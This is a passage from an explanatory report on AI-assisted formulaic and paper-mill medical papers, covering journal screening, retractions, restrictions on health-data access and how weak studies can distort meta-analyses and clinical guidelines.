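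康 also reported on two other publishers. Springer Nature, which published nearly a third of the 341 single-factor NHANES papers described earlier, uses screening tools, AI-assisted methods and human experts to find unethical or fraudulent content. This description leaves unclear how it would treat an NHANES paper with genuine data and a weak design, which might be neither unethical nor fraudulent. The NEJM Group, which publishes the *New England Journal of Medicine*, is testing software that detects AI-generated content and is trying to get authors to disclose more about their use of AI.

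AI detectors are a poor way to find formulaic papers, because most biomedical authors now get some help from an LLM and the detectors don't measure the quality of the study behind the text. Disclosure rules depend on authors' honesty. Frontiers' *Guidelines for authors* require anyone who used AI for text or images to name the tool, version, model and source, and encourage authors to upload every prompt. An honest author will disclose having had some sentences polished, but someone who had an AI agent produce the whole paper has every reason to hide it.

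Journals can also check references. The same guidelines require authors to confirm that any citations an AI tool supplied are accurate, and software can flag citations to sources that don't exist. This catches people who never looked up their sources, but it also flags some real references, as the *Lancet* audit did. An editor should therefore ask the author about a reference the software can't find before rejecting the paper.

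Other tools, such as Imagetwin and Proofig, were designed to find duplicated images, which helps with faked laboratory results but not with a table of regression results from a public survey.

Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant known for finding manipulated images, thinks it is no longer possible to tell real studies from fake ones, according to 康. Accused authors can now also use AI to write long rebuttals in minutes to accusations that may have taken a volunteer days to put together, and an editor then has to read those rebuttals.

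### Advice for editors and reviewers

Jennifer Byrne, a cancer researcher in Sydney who studies paper mills, and Stefan Stender, one of the three geneticists who wrote the standard rejection for Mendelian randomization papers, call their approach "friction". They want to make low-value papers slower and harder to publish without doing the same to good ones. When a manuscript takes almost no time to produce, peer review is probably the slowest step in publishing it, so they think editors should learn to reject quickly and in large numbers, using letters they can adapt to each case.

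They also compile others' recommendations for journals. Authors should analyse the whole dataset unless they can justify using part of it, correct for false discoveries, and explain why the result matters in the population they studied. For some kinds of study, they should register the plan in advance. At least one author should have an institutional email address. Journals should employ their own statistical reviewers, since volunteers often lack the training or time.

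An editor who received the seventh oxidative balance paper would need only a few minutes to search PubMed for earlier papers like it and check whether the authors justified their choice of survey years. If the paper failed both checks, the editor could send a standard rejection without sending it to reviewers.

NHANES data are public, so a statistical reviewer could rerun the analysis with all the available years. This would expose many results that depend on a convenient choice of years, but it wouldn't show how many other pairs of variables the author had tried first.

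Cunha and colleagues give similar advice in a ten-point guide for authors. They tell authors to choose the question before the dataset, find collaborators with the expertise they lack, and cover a whole set of related exposures or outcomes instead of one. The last recommendation would change the literature most, because it would make selective reporting much harder.

Byrne and Stender acknowledge that authors and mills can adapt to new requirements, particularly if journals don't enforce them. An LLM can easily write a paragraph about why a finding matters in the US population. Requiring an institutional email address will catch some careless mills, but it may also stop honest doctors whose hospitals don't provide one. The PubMed search is much harder to get around than either of these requirements.

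### Why journals seldom retract these papers

By September 2025, journals had retracted two papers based on FAERS, according to Retraction Watch. About 100 studies searching the database for safety signals came out in 2021, about 600 in 2024, and more than 600 in 2025 by then. Even counting only those three years, the retraction rate is below one in 600.

*Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* retracted one paper because it listed someone as a co-author without their agreement. *BioMed Research International* retracted the other while its publisher, Wiley, was removing papers linked to paper mills and manipulated peer review. Neither journal retracted its paper because the result was worthless.

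Khouri wasn't surprised, because journals usually need evidence of fraud or a serious error to retract a paper, and these papers may contain neither. "It's useless papers, but they are not fake," he said, then added, "Probably." Matt Spick also expects retractions to be hard to force. By contrast, *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools* (Lumbard and Routledge, 2025) notes that publishers have retracted thousands of fraudulent papers.

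Frontiers, which published many of the 411 copycat papers, has said that none of them would meet its current standards and that adequate checks for redundancy did not exist in 2024. When it made this statement, it announced no plans to retract any. Retracting a paper for breaking a rule that didn't exist when it was submitted would be unfair in some ways, but a reader who finds one of these papers in PubMed cannot tell that Frontiers would now reject it.

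Some formulaic papers contain errors that justify a correction. Khouri found one that reported pulmonary hypertension, high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, as a possible side effect of sildenafil. Doctors prescribe sildenafil for that condition, so many of the patients already had it. For cases like this, Byrne and Stender recommend that readers publish criticisms and that journals issue expressions of concern more quickly. An expression of concern warns readers about a paper without withdrawing it, and may suit a weak but honest study better than a retraction.

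### Data owners who found their data misused

In November 2026, a journal decided within three days of a complaint to retract two papers. Lianne Wolsink and colleagues had published an open dataset from a study of how to detect that someone is hiding information, in which they measured participants' breathing and skin conductance. Wolsink then noticed that two authors had cited the dataset in two journal articles and a preprint about detecting deception from EEG, which records electrical activity in the brain.

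In *Our dataset does not contain EEG data*, Wolsink (2026) writes that she at first suspected a reporting error or her own misunderstanding of the machine learning. But the papers listed EEG channels that her team had never recorded and treated skin conductance and breathing as experimental conditions. The team posted its objections on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research, and wrote to the *Journal of Electronics, Electromedical Engineering, and Medical Informatics*. The editor replied within an hour and asked the authors for an explanation, and the editorial board then decided to retract both papers. By 26 November the journal's website marked them as retracted, although the formal notices had not yet appeared. The preprint had disappeared from its server.

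The people who collected the real data could confirm that the papers described data that don't exist, so the decision didn't require judging whether the conclusions were useful. Fabricated references are also easy to confirm, but publishers had acted on very few of the papers in which the *Lancet* audit found them. Wolsink's case probably moved quickly because someone with authority over the data complained to an editor who was willing to act.

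In August 2026 a small neuroscience journal asked Dorothy Bishop, an emeritus professor of developmental neuropsychology at Oxford, to review a paper that used brain scans she had made public four years earlier. The scans were of 50 people doing language tasks. The paper described the dataset incorrectly and cited studies that didn't support its claims, according to Retraction Watch's *When open data are misused* (2026). The editor was already suspicious, and the journal rejected the paper.

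Bishop expected the authors to try again elsewhere, so she searched for their names. She found two papers from the same year in the *Journal of Neurolinguistics* that were supposedly based on brain scans from the repository she had used. Another reviewer might have missed the misdescription in the first manuscript, because few people know a dataset as well as the person who collected it. Journals could ask data owners to check how a manuscript describes their data. This would work for a laboratory with one or two datasets, but the staff of NHANES couldn't read thousands of manuscripts a year.

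### Should health data stay open?

Maupin, Spick and Geifman argue that completely open access to health data is undesirable. Open data are supposed to protect science from fraud by letting others check results, but people with AI tools can keep drawing on the same data for new papers. The three authors also oppose closing the data completely, because that would be unfair to outsiders and could leave a dataset controlled by people who share one view. They prefer partly restricted access, like the UK Biobank's.

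Researchers must apply for UK Biobank data, pay a fee and sign a legal agreement. A committee checks that the research concerns health and is in the public interest. Most approved users then analyse the data on the Biobank's online platform. Users must return their results and give their application number in every paper. The Biobank publishes each approved question, so readers can compare it with the finished paper.

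The audit that found so many papers drifting from their approved questions also found that about 22 of the 321 papers (7%) had no apparent valid application number. Maupin, Spick and Geifman want the Biobank to disclose every change of question it approves and to consider cancelling applications that drift too far. They also want more attention to whether authors obtained their data legitimately. Journals could do part of this check by looking up the application number before accepting a paper. Some honest authors will have forgotten to include the number, but they can add it quickly.

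Lumbard and Routledge, two editors at *PLOS Medicine*, see openness as a frontline defence against fraud. If authors share their data, others can find impossible values and suspicious patterns. The journal has required data sharing since 2014, with exceptions for legal and ethical reasons. The editors say a vague promise that data are "available on request" is increasingly a warning sign, especially in a study with odd statistics. They concede that transparency is "not a panacea", and Bernard writes that it can't solve industrial-scale fraud by itself.

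The two sides are mostly worried about different papers. Data sharing is a good defence against invented patients, because the invention may be visible in the data, but it does almost nothing to stop someone from searching real NHANES data for a significant p-value, since those data will pass every check. A journal can therefore require authors to share their own data and still refuse papers that merely reuse someone else's. PLOS does both, and Lumbard and Routledge helped write the December editorial on its stricter policy.

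Whether journals or data holders should do the filtering is still disputed. Journals can judge a finished paper, but there are thousands of them, and a rejected author needs only one to accept it. A data holder can stop a project before it starts, whichever journal the author had in mind. But it has to judge the idea before anyone knows the result, and a committee may turn down an unusual question that would have produced a useful finding.

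Registered plans have weaknesses too. An AI agent that can write a paper in 30 minutes can surely write a plan in less, so someone could register thousands of them. Because NHANES data are already available, researchers could also find a significant result first and register the plan afterwards. Registration would still have some value if the plans were public, because readers could see that a group had registered 1,000 plans and published 50 papers, and would know how little those 50 significant results meant. Charging a fee for each plan, or having a committee read them, would make registering thousands much less attractive.

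### Controls on access so far

Requiring approval for data access doesn't seem to be enough to prevent formulaic papers. Between 2022 and 2025, papers using the UK Biobank and MIMIC, which both require an application, multiplied about as fast as papers using NHANES, which anyone can download. Papers using TriNetX, which only member institutions can use, increased much faster. The comparison suggests that controls meant to protect patients' privacy or serve paying members won't stop people with access from producing weak papers. It doesn't prove that controls are useless, because new data and new customers explain part of the growth.

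Some Japanese studies are more selective about who can use their data. Ide and Nakayama describe two national internet surveys, one on COVID-19 and one on tobacco, whose organisers don't post the data but regularly invite outside researchers to collaborate. A third study, a large one that follows people's health over time, invites proposals from researchers who hold a government science grant. Having to work with the people who collected the data probably discourages anyone who wants to produce a paper quickly. The grant requirement also shuts out many beginners, including some who could do good work.

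Byrne and Stender describe a lighter proposal from Suchak and colleagues, in which data providers would give every user a personal access key and an identifier to quote in any resulting paper. The data would stay free, but the provider could see who was downloading them, and an editor could ask for the identifier. For NHANES, this would work better for future surveys than for past ones, because anyone who has already downloaded the files from 1999 to 2018 can keep using or sharing them. Most of the formulaic papers use data from those years.

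## How unreliable papers can affect medical decisions

The copycat papers are still in PubMed, where anyone reviewing the evidence on kidney disease or depression can find them. Most doctors will never read them. If one of the papers does affect a patient, it will most likely be because a systematic review included it and a clinical guideline, which recommends how to treat a condition, relied on that review.

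### From a paper to a prescription

A team reviewing whether diet affects the risk of chronic kidney disease would find the imaginary seventh paper on oxidative balance score along with the other six. The GRADE Working Group warns reviewers to expect such papers in their searches, because they appear in indexed journals and have passed peer review.

Two people then usually check each title and abstract against rules that the team wrote in advance. If the rules allow only trials, or only studies that follow people over time, the seventh paper is excluded, because NHANES measures each person only once. Such rules are probably the best protection against formulaic papers, because they can exclude a paper without anyone having to recognise it as formulaic.

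If a systematic review includes the paper, the reviewers assess it for bias, normally with a checklist. They ask whether the analysis adjusted for age and smoking, and in a formulaic paper it nearly always did. The checklist can't reveal whether the authors also ran 40 other tests and left them out.

The reviewers should also grade their confidence in the evidence as a whole. The GRADE system has four levels, from high to very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, while that from surveys and other observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the grade if the studies seem biased or contradict one another. A guideline panel then weighs the likely benefits against the harms and costs. Low-certainty evidence should usually lead to a cautious recommendation or none. A doctor can still decide that the advice doesn't suit a particular patient.

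Systematic reviews screen out weak studies only if the people preparing them are careful, and some are not. According to *The role of reviewers in the era of systematic reviews and meta-analysis*, paper mills also sell systematic reviews because they can produce them quickly from existing text without collecting data. The people who assemble these reviews are unlikely to exclude weak studies. Guideline authors also sometimes cite individual papers directly, so a paper can get into a guideline without going through a review.

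### How five bad studies can outweigh five good ones

An invented example shows what happens if screening misses the weak studies. Ten equally large studies ask whether a nutrient is linked to a disease when there is actually no link. Five sound studies each find a log odds ratio of 0, meaning no difference in odds, with a standard error of 0.1, which measures how far chance is likely to move a result. The other five teams each tried many analyses and published only one that found a link. Each reports a log odds ratio of 0.2 with the same standard error, which is an odds ratio of 1.22 and a p-value of 0.046. Getting five results at least this strong by chance would take about 220 analyses, which an AI agent could easily run.

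A fixed-effect meta-analysis assumes that all the studies are measuring the same true effect. It averages them, giving more weight to the more precise ones:

weight of each study = 1 / 0.1² = 100

combined effect = (5 × 100 × 0 + 5 × 100 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 0.1

combined standard error = 1 / √1,000 = 0.032

This converts back to an odds ratio of 1.11, with a 95% interval from 1.04 to 1.18 and a p-value of about 0.002. The link now looks established, with a much smaller p-value than any of the ten studies had alone, even though half of them found no link.

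The usual statistical checks wouldn't help much. I², a common measure of disagreement between studies, is 10% here, low enough that most reviewers would ignore it. A random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between studies, gives almost the same interval. Reviewers also look for small studies with suspiciously large effects, but these studies are all the same size.

Grading the evidence would not change the odds ratio of 1.11, but it would show how uncertain that estimate is. If all ten studies are observational, the certainty rating starts at low, and a reviewer who suspects selective reporting would reduce it to very low. A sensible panel would not recommend the nutrient on such weak evidence. Someone who reads only the abstract might still remember the odds ratio without the grade.

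Excluding weak studies changes the number itself:

| Studies in the meta-analysis | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Five sound, five selected | 1.11 | 1.04 to 1.18 |
| Five sound, three selected | 1.08 | 1.01 to 1.16 |
| Five sound, two selected | 1.06 | 0.98 to 1.14 |
| Five sound, one selected | 1.03 | 0.95 to 1.12 |
| Five sound only | 1.00 | 0.92 to 1.09 |

The result stops being significant once the reviewers remove three of the five studies, so they don't have to catch every bad one. If all five used NHANES, the reviewers could remove three without suspecting anyone. Overlapping studies count many of the same participants more than once, so a careful team would keep only one of them.

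This works only if sound studies exist. For some of the single-factor papers that Suchak and colleagues found, there may be no better study of the same question. The reviewers would then be correct to say that the question is still open, but a review with that conclusion is harder to publish.

### What happens when reviewers remove retracted trials

No study seems to have measured how often formulaic papers change the results of real reviews. The closest evidence is about retracted trials, which are easier to trace because journals publish a notice for each one.

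Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, found 1,330 retracted randomised trials and 847 systematic reviews that had included some of them in a meta-analysis. When they repeated 3,902 of the meta-analyses without the retracted trials, the combined effect changed direction in 8.4% and gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0%; both happened in 3.9%. The size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7%.

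The results of meta-analyses with fewer studies changed more often. Results for harms were also more likely to change direction than results for benefits (11.6% compared with 8.0%), probably because side effects are rarer and fewer trials report them.

Fraud doesn't explain all of these changes. Removing any trial from a small meta-analysis makes the result less certain, which may be enough to make it lose significance. Xu and colleagues found that removing trials retracted for data problems changed the significance of 15.7% of results, while removing trials retracted for reasons unrelated to their data changed 16.0%. Some trials in the second group may have had sound data, so a fair comparison would also remove sound trials of the same size and count how many results change.

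Xu and colleagues say that a retracted trial contaminates about three systematic reviews on average, but that average covers only the 312 trials that reviewers had pooled. Including the other 1,018 retracted trials lowers it to about 0.6.

The database they used labelled 172 of the 1,330 trials, or 13%, as paper-mill products. Tang and Cai (2025), in *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews*, looked only at paper-mill articles but included studies of every design. They checked the references of 200,000 systematic reviews in the life sciences against 10,409 retracted paper-mill articles. Only 299 reviews, or 0.15%, had used any of these articles as evidence, and most of those had used just one. The number of affected reviews rose from one in 2015 to 105 in 2023, then fell to 65 in 2024, possibly because journals hadn't yet retracted the newer articles.

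The 0.15% figure is certainly too low for all mill articles, because it includes only retracted ones. Sabel and colleagues estimated that about ten times as many fakes were published in 2023 alone. The figure also leaves out nearly all formulaic papers with real data, which journals seldom retract. However, Tang and Cai didn't examine whether the mill articles had changed any review's conclusions, and a single bad study among 30 may make no difference.

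### From distorted reviews to guidelines

Removing the retracted trials substantially changed at least one result in 68 of the reviews that Xu and colleagues checked. They found 157 guideline documents that had used evidence from these reviews. The guidelines didn't necessarily give bad advice, because a panel may have used a different part of the review.

A 2006 review compared droperidol and granisetron, two drugs for nausea after surgery. Across its 19 trials, patients on droperidol were 36% more likely to feel sick. Journals later retracted 16 of those trials, and the remaining three showed no clear difference between the drugs. A 2014 guideline cited the review but didn't use the 36% figure. The guideline did call the safety of anti-nausea drugs "well established", citing meta-analyses and a large amount of clinical data. Journals have since retracted all eight of the review's trials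 on whether droperidol causes dizziness.

In another case, a retracted trial may have influenced a recommendation. A 2019 guideline on unexplained infertility said doctors shouldn't offer aromatase inhibitors alone, because they had no benefit over the older drug clomiphene. One of its sources was a review of four trials, including the retracted one, that showed no clear difference between clomiphene and letrozole, an aromatase inhibitor, in the number of dominant follicles (those likely to release an egg). Without the retracted trial, women on letrozole had 0.2 more such follicles on average, with a narrow interval of 0.17 to 0.23. The analysis doesn't show whether letrozole would have led to more births.

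Some guidelines also cite retracted work directly. *Retracted Publications Referenced in Clinical Guidelines* (Besançon, Cabanac and Weber-Boer) checked 20,553 guidelines and found 487 (2.4%) that cited a publication that a journal retracted only afterwards. But 107 guidelines cited publications that journals had retracted more than five years earlier. Besançon and colleagues read a sample of 42 citations of retracted work, and none mentioned the retraction.

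Reviews and guidelines that rely on unreliable papers are rarely corrected. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, a 2026 review, cites a finding that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction. *Does identification of misconduct in studies affect medical guidelines?* quotes an earlier study in which Avenell and colleagues traced one group of discredited trial reports to 68 reviews, guidelines and later trials. They judged that 13 guidelines or reviews would probably reach different findings without those reports. By 2018, only one of the 68 publications seemed to have been reassessed. Retraction is also slow, so a mistake can remain in a guideline even when the journal does everything right.

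### The Pharmakon papers

*Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research* (McIntosh, 31 August 2026) reported on nearly 2,000 papers connected to the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network, which was a scheme for selling authorship rather than a real group of scientists. Clinical guidelines cited 12 of the papers, policy documents cited 57, and patents cited 480.

Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) said that guidelines, policy documents and patents all cite such studies frequently. That is fair for patents, which cite about 24% of the papers, but guidelines cite only about 0.6%. For comparison, *Machine Learning to Promote Translational Research* (2024) reported that patents cited 7% of 43,091 British dementia papers. The two collections differ in subject and age, so this doesn't show that inventors are especially drawn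 to mill papers. A patent may also cite a paper only as background. Still, the figures suggest that some papers from a scheme like this do get used.

McIntosh, Sinclair and Linacre (2026) describe in *Beyond Retractions* an investigation that began in March 2022, when an academic complained on Twitter about plagiarism. They noticed that the suspect paper's funder, the Pharmakon Neuroscience Research Network in Dhaka, was missing from a registry of research organisations, and that the corresponding author had given two almost identical Hotmail addresses. A full-text search for "Pharmakon Neuroscience" then found over 130 publications. One graduate student was an author on all of them, and some authors' affiliations were hotels or private addresses. The student left his university later that year, but journals have retracted only three of the papers.

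After exclusions, McIntosh and colleagues had 120 papers that named the network, compared with nearly 2,000 in the August analysis. According to Retraction Watch, each paper in the August analysis has at least one co-author who lists the network as an affiliation. That set is most likely larger because it includes other papers by the same people. If so, the evidence against many of those papers is much weaker, since somebody who once bought a place on an author list may also have done honest research. McIntosh and colleagues add that some people may not have known they were listed as authors.

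The network was active mainly from 2019 to 2022, so authors can't have used ChatGPT for most of the papers that name the network. Neither analysis identifies any paper as AI-written, and the 120 papers are described as research and review articles rather than database studies. The case shows that papers from a suspected mill can reach guidelines, but not how often AI-generated or formulaic papers do.

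### Other ways weak papers can do damage

A worthless paper takes up people's time even if no guideline ever cites it. If each of the 11,577 excess papers from 2025 had two reviewers who each spent five hours on it, the reviews would have taken about 116,000 hours, or more than 60 years of full-time work, not counting rejected manuscripts. Reviewers could have spent some of that time checking a trial. The *eNeuro* editorial also mentions scientists who waste money trying to build on false results. For example, a laboratory might spend a year looking for the mechanism behind a link that doesn't exist.

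Weak papers can also make good ones harder to find. The number of studies searching the FAERS database for drug-safety signals rose about sixfold from 2021 to 2024. If the number of real new side effects stayed the same, a pharmacist looking for them had about six times as many studies to read.

A misleading drug-safety claim may reach patients through a news story without passing through a review or a guideline. Someone who reads that their diabetes drug causes panic attacks might stop taking it without knowing how the risk compares with the benefit. This seems to be the quickest way for a formulaic paper to harm someone.

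Doctors and patients can also get a weak paper's claim from an AI system, which may have learned it in training or found it in a search. If someone asks about oxidative balance and kidney disease, the system could find six papers that agree and report a consistent link without detecting that all six use data from the same survey. Filtering out retracted papers might not help, because these six may never be retracted.

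The GRADE Working Group fears that models trained on corrupted literature will repeat its errors. This is plausible, though the size of the effect is unknown. *The Human Guarantee* (2026), an open letter from early-career geoscientists, cites a separate finding that repeated training on AI-generated data can make models worse under some conditions. This decline affects the model in general and could happen even if every medical claim in the data were true.

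AI could also improve the filters. Software can do the tedious work of checking, across thousands of papers, whether an NHANES paper used all the available survey years or whether five others had already tested the same pair of variables. *Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) presents a tool for checking the quality of studies at scale. Cummins warns that its judgements are fallible and shouldn't be the final word on any study.

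### Why the harm may be small

There is a good case that formulaic papers have little effect on patients. They mostly appear in mid-ranking journals, and many probably have few readers. Even heavily cited ones may not be widely read. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) describes an analysis of over 33,000 cancer articles, in which suspect papers had unusually many citations but low readership, apparently because paper mills had inflated the citation counts.

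Treatment guidelines also rest mainly on randomised trials. A panel deciding whether to recommend a blood-pressure drug has no reason to consult a cross-sectional survey, however many papers use it. The figures from Tang and Cai and from Besançon and colleagues fit this view, since retracted papers appear in only a small share of reviews and guidelines.

Weak medical evidence is also much older than LLMs. In an IAI TV interview, John Ioannidis cites a study of 1,567 medical interventions in which only 5.6% had high-quality evidence of benefit. The other 94% may still work, but doctors were already making most decisions with imperfect evidence. Vowels and Cummins find that substantial problems are common even in randomised trials and in research with major public funding. If so, a few thousand extra NHANES papers might affect medical decisions less than a handful of badly run trials.

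This argument is fairly convincing for drugs and surgery. It is weaker for nutrition, pollution and rare side effects, where trials are rare or impossible. Formulaic papers are often about diet or pollutants. Tang and Cai give an example from such a field. In January 2023, a US federal rule added uterine cancer to the list of health conditions related to the World Trade Center attacks. One of its sources was a systematic review that included at least five retracted paper-mill articles. Nobody could run a trial of exposure to the dust, so the government had to rely on other evidence. The rule may well have been right anyway, and it would have given more people access to care.

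Even an unreliable paper that hardly anyone has read can affect a review, because the review team searches for every study on its question. If only six papers exist on a topic, each can have a large effect on the review's conclusion.

### Has a patient been harmed?

There seems to be no documented case of patient harm traced to an AI-generated formulaic paper. The *eNeuro* editorial lists medical harm among the dangers of fraud and gives the example of a retracted paper that claimed to diagnose autism, but it doesn't identify anyone the paper harmed. According to CIDRAP, Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, said that fabricated references directly affect patients because doctors base treatment on guidelines, but this describes a risk rather than a known injury.

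It may be too early for such a case to appear. In the British dementia research, papers were cited in a clinical trial an average of 6.6 years after publication. Guidelines may cite papers sooner, but most of the papers from the surge are less than four years old.

Such harm would also be very hard to trace. A patient who takes a useless supplement or stops a useful drug will rarely know which papers influenced the advice. The guideline behind the advice may cite a review that cites 40 studies, and the patient might have become ill even with better advice.

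A more practical test would be to repeat Xu and colleagues' analysis with formulaic papers instead of retracted trials. Researchers could find every meta-analysis that includes one of the 341 single-factor NHANES papers or the 411 copycat papers, remove those papers and recalculate the result. They could then check which guidelines relied on the results that changed.
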